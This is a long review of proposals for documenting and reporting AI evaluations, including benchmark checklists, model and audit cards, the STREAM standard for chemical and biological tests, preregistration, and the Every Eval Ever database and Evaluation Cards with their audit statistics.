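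Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) explain in *EvalCards* why datasheets, model cards and BenchmarkCards aren't enough for today's general-purpose models. A datasheet describes a set of questions but not the conditions under which a model answered them. The model card template has room for results, but no instruction to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, and no separate section for safety tests. A BenchmarkCard covers one benchmark, but a buyer usually wants to see one model's results on many.

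Developers now report safety tests in documents called "model cards" or "system cards". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, find little consistency in the details these documents give.

### Documents about a benchmark

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) compiled 46 good practices for benchmark makers. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and kept only practices that benchmark makers control and that the interviewees agreed on. The practices cover design, software, documentation and maintenance. They include reporting how well a person and a random guesser would do, publishing a script that reproduces the benchmark's results, and naming someone to contact about errors.

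They then scored 24 benchmarks, giving 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it and 0 for ignoring it. At least two reviewers assessed each benchmark and agreed on the scores. Quality varied widely, and most of the benchmarks did not report whether their results were statistically significant. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) point out in *PREP-Eval* that seventeen had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results.

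Reuel and colleagues consider a benchmark reasonably good if it averages 10 points, but a benchmark can reach that average despite serious gaps. One that fully met ten of the 14 design criteria and scored zero on the other four would average 10.7, even if one of those four was defining what the benchmark tests.

Unlike BetterBench, which is an assessment by outsiders, an Eval Factsheet is a form that a test's own makers can fill in. In *Eval Factsheets* (2025), Bordes, Ross and colleagues, all from Meta, wrote 27 questions about who made a test and why, what it measures, where its data come from, how it works, and what evidence there is that it is reliable and valid. Some answers are mandatory and others only recommended. Many model cards can refer to the same factsheet, so developers don't have to describe a popular benchmark again each time they use it.

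As examples, they completed factsheets for ImageNet, the programming test HumanEval and the conversation test MT-Bench. The MT-Bench factsheet reports that the judge, GPT-4, agreed with people 80% of the time and favors certain styles. A chance-corrected figure, such as kappa, would be more useful to readers. If the judge and the people had only two options and chose each half the time, 80% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.6.

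### Documents about a model's results

Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on how researchers and developers report evaluations, and sorted the problems into three groups: readers can't reproduce the results, can't find or understand them, or can't hold anyone responsible for them. An EvalCard is a short form that addresses all three. It lists the languages and types of input tested, gives each score with its metric and prompting method, and has separate sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The wider framework also calls for a procedure for readers to dispute a result.

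They tried to fill in the form for three models from public documents:

- For OLMo 2, an open model, they often had to consult other papers to find out which metric a score used. Its developers reported safety as a single average of 80.6 over six datasets. Six scores near 80 would give that average, but so would five scores of about 97 and one of zero.
- For Qwen3, Alibaba's announcement mentioned 119 languages in training without clearly saying which ones the company had tested. Dhar and colleagues traced 63 through the benchmarks it cited. They found no specific safety evaluations for the version they examined.
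- For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google's announcement described an internal safety review but gave no concrete findings.

The form can't distinguish a test that a developer never ran from one that it ran and didn't publish. Both appear as "N.A".

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is much more detailed and covers only benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. Each has a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a full standard, worth one. For instance, a report should describe who the human graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed. It should also state what result would count as evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the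 developer chose that threshold before the test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, apparently by pairing those that apply to alternative kinds of test. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

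Two of their examples show why the omissions matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. When the test's makers ran the version they recommend, in which the model must find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest.

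All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers weren't trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they applied, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose companies that already published a lot, which suggests reporting elsewhere was worse.

### Documents about the auditors and the run

None of these forms covers in detail the terms on which an evaluator worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each item, it also asks them to justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of the result.

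They scored 20 evaluation reports from developers, governments and independent testers on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment. Only three reports included any information about integrity, and most of that concerned the people who supplied human baselines, not the evaluators. No report specified when its findings would be out of date, for example after the developer retrained the model.

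These scores measure openness, not quality. A report could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

*Rollout Cards* recommends publishing the record of each agent's run, including the agent's actions and environment, along with the rule used to score it, so that researchers who doubt the rule can apply another one to the same run. The paper also audits 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation code and documents how they report failures, drop them or absorb them into the score.

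*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives agent benchmarks an average disclosure score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the agent papers reported what the evaluation cost. None fully specified its harness, mainly because they identified the software by a label that its owners can later attach to a different version. The audit is a small pilot, and its authors aren't sure they used the right scoring scheme, so the gap is more informative than the exact scores.

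The table compares the main proposals. It leaves out *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project from EvalCards despite the name.

| Proposal | What it describes | Main fields | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | A benchmark | Design, software, documentation, maintenance | People who make or choose benchmarks |
| Eval Factsheets | A test and its method | Makers, purpose, data, judge, reliability | Researchers and others choosing or repeating a test |
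| EvalCards | One model's results on many tests | Languages, metrics, prompts, safety results, outside assessments | Users with any level of expertise, and regulators |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in a model report | Threat, grading, elicitation, uncertainty, human baseline, interpretation | Outsiders who want to check a safety claim |
| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an audit | Auditors, scope, method, access, integrity, review | Regulators, other auditors and the public |
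| Rollout Cards | An agent's runs | Task, actions, environment, scoring rule | Researchers who want to re-score the runs |

### A report on an invented test

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 58% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, safely below the 65% that would worry the company. The full report might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What it tells the reader |
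|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether the model could help a beginner with dangerous experiments. The company set the 65% threshold before the test | The score bears on a definite claim |
| Questions | 100, drawn at random from 400 | The 95% interval runs from 48% to 68%, which includes the threshold |
| Model | The public version, with safeguards on. It refused 20 questions, which counted as wrong | It got 58 of the other 80 right, or 72.5% |
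| Elicitation | One attempt per question, no tools | The score is a lower bound on what the model can do |
| Grading | Two chemists, who agreed on 97 of 100 answers | Careless marking probably doesn't explain the result |
| Human baseline | Ten specialists averaged 52% on the same questions | The model beat the specialists, so the threshold may be too high |
| Evaluator | The developer's own staff, with no outside review | Nobody independent has checked the work |
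| Earlier trials | Three prompts, which scored 58%, 64% and 69% | The company published the lowest score |

Someone who read only the announcement would conclude that the model was safe. The entry on refusals alone overturns that conclusion, because if a user got round the safeguards and the model then answered just half of the 20 refused questions correctly, it would score 68%. The human baseline and the last row also give readers reason to doubt the threshold and the developer's good faith, respectively. The entry on grading changes nothing, but a reader would have to see it to know that.

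STREAM has criteria for the first six rows, and Audit Cards cover the evaluator. STREAM also has a criterion for results under alternative conditions, which might reveal the other two prompts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes the most direct request to report earlier trials.

### Registering the plan before the test

A report written after an evaluation can describe the published test accurately and still omit tests that gave different results. Carro and colleagues warn that factsheets alone can "wash" questionable practices after the fact. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data.

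Medicine adopted registration first, and psychology followed after many of its findings failed to replicate. Researchers in a large 2015 project repeated published psychology studies and got statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. One cause of the failed replications was p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

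AI evaluators can do the same thing faster, because another run may take seconds and cost pennies. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers, among other things. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as proof that the finding was robust.

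Vaccaro's template requires researchers to name the exact model version, include the full prompt, and decide beforehand how to treat refusals and malformed answers. They must also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried. Trying many prompts can produce a false positive even when researchers act in good faith. If a researcher tests 15 prompts for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

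PREP-Eval is a six-phase evaluation protocol that includes preregistration. In the first three phases, evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, and write and register a project plan. In the last three, they collect data, analyse them and draw conclusions. They record the final report alongside the plan and explain any departures from it. If the subject is sensitive, they can keep the plan private or share it only with a reviewer.

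In the invented example, the developer could have registered a rule to report the highest score from three prompts. It would then have had to publish the 69% or explain why it had changed the rule. Preregistration would also expose a developer that ran ten benchmarks and reported only the six on which its model did well, or that changed the metric after seeing the results.

Evaluators who register a plan can still explore, as long as they label those results as exploratory, so the objection that registration prevents exploration is weak. A more serious problem is that someone can run the whole test in secret, choose the most flattering version and then register it as a plan. This is hard to do with a clinical trial, which takes years and needs patients, but easy with a benchmark. Carro and colleagues reply that public registration discourages it, because reviewers may ask for changes that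 are hard to make once a study is finished. That works only if someone reviews the plan. Vaccaro's rule about pilot tests also depends on researchers being honest about them.

The evidence from other sciences is encouraging but indirect. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we'd expect if registration reduced selective reporting, but researchers who choose to register may already be more careful. There is no such evidence yet for PREP-Eval itself. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with one hypothetical case and five existing studies, to which they applied it retrospectively. They advise against using it for purely exploratory work, for routine tests with settled methods, or when time is very short.

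### Burden, uptake and empty answers

BetterBench, Eval Factsheets and STREAM together contain 101 criteria and questions, many of which overlap. McCaslin and colleagues say that evaluators can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, since a careful evaluator already knows the answers, and they supply a three-page template. Carro and colleagues argue that planning saves money because it can reveal problems, such as a test having too few questions, before anyone pays to run the test. These arguments are convincing for a large developer testing for weapons risks, but less so for a small group. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that extra reporting could take time away from the audit itself.

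The proposals also conflict on whether developers can save work by referring to information published elsewhere. Bordes and colleagues want developers to refer to a shared factsheet instead of repeating it. Under STREAM, information counts only if it appears in the model report itself, because readers may otherwise miss it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full description of a benchmark elsewhere and repeat in the report only what changes the meaning of the score, such as the human baseline or a departure from the usual format.

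Low uptake is harder to address. Regulators can require clinical trials to be registered, and conferences can require a completed checklist with machine learning papers, but a developer that publishes its own model report usually faces no such requirement. Vaccaro therefore asks conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard, but this would have little effect on reports that never go through them. Reed and colleagues are more hopeful that developers will copy one another, since each of the three reports they studied had useful details that the others lacked.

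It is also unclear how much readers would gain. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts and heard that evaluation reports mostly serve other evaluators, while policymakers have little time to read them and do so only at a high level. Dhar and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown their format to be useful, and propose testing whether it helps readers spot an unsupported claim.

People can also complete a form without thinking hard about it. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. Instead of "Does it describe how the test was developed?", which is easy to answer vaguely, they ask about the question writers' expertise and whether anyone checked the answer key independently. Specific questions make evasion easier to see, but they don't guarantee that the answers are true or that the test is good. McCaslin and colleagues say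 that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed.

Factsheets can contain honest mistakes. The example factsheet for MT-Bench calls it a continuously updated arena but also gives its size as 80 questions. The description seems to belong to Chatbot Arena. The form is meant for people who don't know these tests, and they may not notice the mistake.

### What to publish and what to withhold

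Some information is dangerous to publish. A full account of a weapons test could teach people how to make weapons, and a full account of a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards) could help people use it.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute addresses this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, the international network of government institutes that also wrote the guidance on splitting benchmarks. The document recommends maximising transparency by default, because readers need details to interpret a result and decide whether it applies to their own use, and other researchers need them to repeat the test and find its flaws. Evaluators should also give confidence intervals for almost all results and disclose any relationship with the developer.

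The institute makes exceptions for datasets with hazardous content, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in training data. For these, it recommends selective disclosure, in which evaluators adjust the detail to the audience. The public might learn how experts wrote and validated a set of questions about weapons, and perhaps see some synthetic examples. A government institute could receive the questions themselves under suitable controls, and the developer could receive the successful attacks in order to fix the weaknesses.

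STREAM lets a developer black out the dangerous parts of an example question, provided that readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues' invented example leaves out the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers still learn that the answer includes four steps in about 600 words and that the question is of average difficulty for the test. A developer that can't publish a detail at all can give it to an independent body and include a statement from that body in the report.

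Contamination is a weaker reason than danger for keeping example questions secret. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single question reveals little of a private test. Anthropic's Claude 4 report, for instance, describes 33 private questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers can't tell whether they require planning or only the recall of facts. But the institute thinks that preventing much contamination requires withholding a large share of a test, because developers can generate new training questions from any they have seen.

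Withholding that much makes errors hard to find, as the faulty FrontierMath problems showed. The institute suggests that impartial bodies, including members of its own network, hold the secret questions and run the tests. These bodies could also check the answer keys, but readers would need to know whether they had, because a statement that an institute has received the questions is not evidence that the answers are right.

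## Shared formats and what they reveal about public reporting

Someone has to fill in cards, factsheets and checklists. Software can instead collect published results, put them into one format, and show where details are missing. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, has built two connected systems that do this. Every Eval Ever is a format and database for evaluation results, and Evaluation Cards is a website that combines those results with information about benchmarks and models.

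### A common record for results

The shared format grew out of a 2024 workshop. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held about 230,000 results by May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results arrived in 31 formats.

Each record describes one evaluation run in four blocks:

- Source: the organisation that produced the result, its relationship to the model's developer, and whether the result comes from a run or from a leaderboard or paper.
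- Model: the model's name and how the evaluators ran it, either through a company's online service or on their own machines.
- Settings: details such as the temperature and the limit on the length of a reply.
- Results: each score, with its scale and whether higher or lower is better.

Contributors can also attach a file of the model's individual answers.

The last block matters because the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text:

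perplexity = exp(L / N)

Perplexity is calculated from a model's total prediction error and the length of the text, which can be counted in tokens or words. For the same text and the same total error, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher who compared one model's per-token figure with another's per-word figure could mistake a difference in units for a difference in quality.

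Converters translate the output of three common harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI), and volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. The converters also need checking. When lm-eval-harness gives no numeric score for an answer, its converter enters 0 and marks the answer wrong, so a missing score looks like a mistake by the model.

A record only has to identify the source, harness, model and result. Contributors can enter "unknown" for the harness version and leave out the settings. Batzner and colleagues allowed these gaps so that they could include results that a stricter standard would exclude, but many records therefore lack the details needed to rerun the tests.

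The database also keeps conflicting results. For instance, LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores have separate records that identify the harness. The maintainers don't decide which of two valid runs is correct. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had used an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one. To correct a result, they add a new record and link it to the old one. Retracted results stay in the database with a flag, so others can still repeat earlier analyses. Nobody had disputed a record when the paper came out, so these rules are untested.

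### One score from a leaderboard

Stanford's HELM Capabilities leaderboard gives GPT-4o a score of 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Evaluation Cards* traces this score through both systems. The leaderboard has six scores for the model, one for each of five benchmarks plus their mean of 0.634. Every Eval Ever stores all six in a single record, which lists Stanford as a third-party evaluator.

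The Evaluation Cards software then splits the record into six results. It files the 0.713 score under MMLU-Pro, next to other organisations' scores. It also keeps the date of the GPT-4o version and the leaderboard's own name for the metric. It labels the mean as a summary and leaves it out of wider averages.

The record lists the HELM version and the service that ran GPT-4o as unknown, and it omits the temperature and reply limit. HELM saves those last two settings when it runs a test, and the converter can read them from the run files. They are missing apparently because the contributor used the leaderboard's summary instead.

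### An attempt to reproduce HELM results

Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three small open models and used the common format to compare their results with the official ones, answer by answer. IBM Research describes the overall agreement as good, but some exceptions were serious.

In 39 of the 42 comparisons, the questions could be matched by content. The other three involved Entity-Matching, a test about pairs of product listings. HELM selects 1,000 pairs at random from a fixed starting point, which should produce the same pairs every time. But a newer version of pandas, a data-handling library, put the listings in a different order, so HELM selected 1,000 different pairs. The question numbers still matched, so anyone who compared results by number would have compared answers to different questions.

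In the official results for a reasoning test, all of the answers from the model Pythia-6.9B were blank and scored zero. The model had written answers, but each began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop. The rerun used different software to run the model, and some of the model's answers earned points.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. The test uses a temperature of 1, so answers vary between runs. If a model has a chance *p* of getting a question right, two runs will agree on it with probability

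p² + (1 − p)²

With *p* at 0.04 for every question, this gives 92%, so random variation could explain the disagreement. Batzner and colleagues couldn't explain some smaller differences, mostly in Pythia's answers.

HELM is a favourable case because it publishes its recipes and detailed records. Even so, one benchmark in 14 had become a different test without anyone changing its recipe.

### The cost of running everything again

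Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the stored results would cost up to about $370,000. They assume 1,000 questions per result, with 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each reply, and add 60% for a model judge. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, one result costs

0.16 × $5 + 0.032 × $25 = $1.60

and 230,000 results cost $368,000. With a very cheap model and no judge, the total is about $4,000.

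They call these estimates conservative, and 20 tokens is very short for a reply. Most of the replies in Verma's experiment on school arithmetic ran past 256 tokens. If replies averaged 300 tokens, the total at the higher prices would be about $1.8 million, even without a judge. But many of the models are small and cheap to run. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to the collection's value, and people save that money only if the records are detailed enough for them to trust the old scores.

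### How Evaluation Cards joins the data

Evaluation Cards takes run data from Every Eval Ever and model details, such as size and release date, from public catalogues. Its benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system in which a language model writes each description from the benchmark's paper and dataset page, and other software checks it against those sources.

To join these sources, the software has to match different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In samples of 200 names each, it was right for 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. Merging two different benchmarks can create a false disagreement between evaluators, while splitting one benchmark into two can hide that two organisations tested the same thing.

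Each score gets a path with up to five levels:

1. Family, a group of related benchmarks
2. Composite, a published collection that combines several benchmarks
3. Benchmark, a single test
4. Split, a part of the test, such as algebra
5. Metric, the scoring rule

GPT-4o's score of 0.713 is listed under the HELM family, the HELM Capabilities composite and the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The metric is correct answers after written reasoning, and there is no split. This path lets readers trace a broad claim to the result behind it, but it isn't always clear which level a test belongs to. The paper uses MMLU-Pro as an example of a benchmark, while the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* uses it as an example of a composite.

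The coalition interviewed evaluators and policy staff about what they needed to know. The paper's abstract gives the number of interviews as ten, but the paper lists twelve participants, so twelve is probably right. Policy staff wanted clear conclusions, so the website has a summary view with plain sentences, such as a warning that nobody documented how the evaluators prompted the model. Its research view lists the missing settings.

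### Four signals and the June 2026 audit

The website computes four signals, which the coalition also used to audit its whole collection of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper reports 101,843 results in its abstract and 101,955 in its body. The *Quickstart* has the larger figure for June, so the abstract is probably out of date.

| Signal | What it checks | Audit result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record include the temperature and reply limit and, for agents, the harness, plan and limits? | 96.5% of 50,461 results lack at least one |
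| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry? | The median benchmark has 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and did anyone else? | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark have one reporter |
| Comparability | Do scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale? | 51.9% of 181 groups with several organisations do |

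The coalition doesn't turn the signals into grades. It warns that developers might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when the score shows only that the fields are filled in.

### Missing settings

A result can pass the reproducibility check even if neither the prompt nor the random seed is reported. The order of the examples in a prompt can change a score greatly, so a result that passes may still be impossible to reproduce. A result can also fail because no temperature is reported, even though some reasoning models don't let users set one.

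The gap is worst for agents, because none of their records include the plan or limits. These details can change which model looks better. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% and Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent. When the scaffold was Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 77.8%.

Published figures for how often evaluators report the temperature differ partly because they are calculated differently. Batzner and colleagues give 23%, IBM Research gives "less than 25%", and the audit's results work out to 6.1%. The first two are the same figure, an average in which each of the 31 formats counts equally. The audit counts individual results. If one format had 9,900 results without a temperature and another had 100 results with one, the average across formats would be 50%, but only 1%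 of results would include a temperature. The two collections also differ in content.

IBM Research compares its temperature figure with another, that model providers identify the service that ran the model 2% of the time. But the 2% is a share of individual results. Averaged across formats, the figure is 27%, slightly higher than the one for temperature. Neither the temperature figure nor the service figure measures how open model providers in particular are, because most of the results came from other people. About 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers.

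The GPT-4o record shows that a setting missing from the database may have been published elsewhere, so the share of evaluations whose settings nobody published must be lower than the 96.5% of collected records that lack a setting. The 96.5% also isn't an estimate for AI evaluation as a whole, because the collection overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models.

The figure has already fallen. *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the homepage of the EvalEval Coalition's website, now covers 134,652 results and reports that 78% of them leave out at least one setting. Some of the change may come from a new definition, because the coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* now also asks developers about the number of attempts and the reasoning budget, among other things. New data could also explain the drop. If the original results still had the same gaps,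 about a third of the added results would need to be fully documented to bring the figure down to 78%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that evaluators have become more open. *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, a guide on the same website, still says that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation, close to the June figure.

### What the completeness figure measures

The median completeness score of 10.7% equals three fields out of 28. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description score 93% on completeness and the others score 11%. If the same is true of the whole collection, the median is low mostly because two thirds of the benchmarks have no description in the database. The coalition could then raise it to about 93% by generating descriptions for another 107 benchmarks,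 even if benchmark makers added no documentation of their own.

The figure is therefore poor evidence about how well benchmark makers document their work. Bean and colleagues read the papers themselves and found that most define what they set out to measure. Even a fully described benchmark can't reach 100%, because the fields for a preregistration link and for whether the benchmark is still maintained are empty throughout the collection.

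### Developers and outside evaluators

The collection has results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' records for these pairs contain none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contain 16.6% of them on average.

Developers may be less open, but the gap probably also depends on how results reach the database. When an outsider runs a test with a common harness, the converter can copy the settings automatically. A developer's scores are more likely to come from an announcement or a leaderboard that omits the settings. Developers are still responsible for some of the gap. The essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes OpenAI for leaving the number of trials or the way it ran the test out of many reported results, and Reed and colleagues found similar gaps in three developers' reports.

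Third parties supplied 92% of the results now on the website, so when only one organisation reports a result, it isn't necessarily the developer. Scores from more than one organisation are also much more common on popular tests. On MMLU-Pro, 41.4% of the 401 models have them.

Scores reported only by the developer make up 15.1% of the total for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance because the collection can't include tests that developers don't publish. The categories are also rough, since a language model assigned them from the benchmarks' names alone. It classed JudgeBench, a test of model judges, as a law benchmark until a reviewer corrected it.

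### When organisations disagree

*Evaluation Cards* also reports that scores diverge in only 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter, far below the 51.9%. There are about 900 such pairs, but only 181 groups in which different organisations' scores can be compared on the same metric. Most of the pairs therefore can't show a disagreement, so the 7.2% underestimates how often organisations disagree. The 51.9% is a better estimate, but it is based on few cases.

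Those cases may come largely from one benchmark. The paper's text reports six models with conflicting scores on MMLU-Pro, but its screenshot of the website shows 82 out of 172. If the screenshot and the audit count the same way, MMLU-Pro accounts for nearly all of the 181 groups.

In the screenshot, the model QwQ-32B scores 76.4% according to Artificial Analysis and 12.0% on a Hugging Face leaderboard. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so 12% is close to guessing and suggests a problem with the test set-up. The gap for Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% in one organisation's test and 61.8% in another's, is harder to interpret. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the paper doesn't say which one it means, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

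The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a difference of two problems is 6.7 points. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, two runs with identical settings would differ by at least that much more than 60% of the time. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so random variation would almost never produce a 5-point gap. Even a 2-point gap, which the website wouldn't flag, would probably have a real cause. A threshold based on each test's standard error would work better for both benchmarks.

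The homepage now lists disagreement between parties at 21%, less than half the June figure, and doesn't explain the change. There were only 181 groups in June, so one large new source could have caused it. The coalition asks people who quote its figures to give the snapshot date.

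## What research workshops on evaluation have argued

The EvalEval Coalition, which built Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, came out of a series of research workshops that began in 2023. Other groups have held similar meetings. The publications from these meetings don't all carry the same weight. A call for papers gives the organisers' view before the meeting, and a talk or an accepted paper gives its author's view. Conclusions that the participants agreed on are much rarer.

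### Early calls for better evaluation

In April 2022, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on evaluation standards. The workshop's organisers were mainly concerned with research practice. They wanted published results to be reliable enough for others to build on, and researchers to have reasons to follow good methods. After ChatGPT came out that November, many workshops took on the wider subject of how AI systems affect people.

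The GEM workshops (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) have stayed closer to research practice. ACL's *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop*, the call for the July 2026 meeting, describes evaluation as "far from solved" and points out that errors become harder to spot as models improve. The meeting included ReproNLP, a shared task run every year since 2021. Participants repeat human evaluations from older papers and measure how closely the new results match the old ones. The task is meant to show how researchers should design and report evaluations so that others can reproduce them.

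Two papers in the *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Generation, Evaluation and Metrics (GEM²)* (2025) concern validity. Dada, Koraş and colleagues tested 12 models adapted to biomedicine on six clinical tasks, and 11 did worse than the general models they were based on. Earlier studies had reported gains from this kind of training, but mostly on multiple-choice questions. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues ranked the same models with several widely used bias measures and got different rankings, much as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

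### The 2023 meetings on social impact

The coalition's own series started from the complaint that there was no official standard for assessing the social impact of generative AI, or even for deciding which impacts to assess. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) describes how the work began, with two workshops of thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. In the first they listed and sorted possible impacts, and in the second they asked which were feasible to evaluate.

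Thirty more researchers then worked on the framework at a session of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in Chicago in June 2023. The session was part of CRAFT, a track that connects computer scientists with people from fields such as journalism, community organising and art. Participants went through the existing evaluations for text, images, audio and video, and a group of researchers spent a year reviewing the literature.

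The resulting framework has two parts. The first covers what evaluators can examine in a base system, one with no particular use in view:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance between groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

The second covers effects that depend on how society uses the system, such as inequality and the concentration of authority. Testing the base system can show whether it writes warmer reference letters for men than for women, but no test of the model alone can show whether employers then hire fewer women.

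Solaiman and colleagues present their guide as a move towards a standard approach, but also write that bias evaluation "cannot be fully standardized and static". Protected groups and views of what is offensive differ between countries. An automatic stereotype detector may also flag a factual statement, such as that lactose intolerance is common in some population. The two positions are compatible if the standard is a common list of impacts to consider, with different tests for each setting, which is the most natural reading of the guide.

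Contributors could choose whether to be named as authors, so the paper is the closest thing the series has to a joint conclusion. It represents only the views of those who signed it.

### NeurIPS 2024 and the founding of the coalition

The next meeting, Evaluating Evaluations, took place at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 15 December 2024. The official description, NeurIPS's *Evaluating Evaluations*, says there is still no standard for assessing social impact. It also says that researchers have no standard way to document where an evaluation applies and how useful it is, which discourages developers from adopting existing evaluations. The workshop's own page, EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations*, puts most emphasis on including people other than AI experts in shaping evaluations.

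EvalEval's programme opened with a panel on incentives and on what makes an evaluation robust. The panellists included Abigail Jacobs, who co-wrote *Measurement and Fairness*, and Su Lin Blodgett, who had led the audit of stereotyping benchmarks. In the afternoon, small groups discussed how to choose from many evaluations, what the available tools lacked, and how to check reliability and construct validity. A later session on developing a coalition considered five possible areas of joint work: measurement modelling, criteria for judging evaluations, documentation standards, a repository, and an annual scorecard.

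EvalEval's *Accepted Papers* lists nine talks and 20 posters, each based on a paper of no more than two pages. Wallach and colleagues presented the first version of their measurement framework at the workshop. Other papers covered whether a benchmark called ETHICS is really about ethics, and whether institutions can capture crowdsourced evaluations. The list shows what interested the reviewers, but the papers don't share a common position.

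In an early draft of its call, EvalEval promised a report on the findings, policy recommendations, a documentation framework and a repository within three months. The first result was a coalition, which EvalEval announced in *Next Steps*. There it also offered the slides and group discussion notes, and asked for comments on a prototype "social impact card". Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, host the coalition, which has three groups, for research, infrastructure and organisation. The repository and the documentation tool followed in 2026, as Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards.

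### Why practitioners don't use public tests

One of the Vancouver posters helps explain why published evaluations go unused. For *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people whose jobs involved checking language model systems for harms such as stereotyping. Half worked at large technology companies and the rest at start-ups, other large firms and a non-profit.

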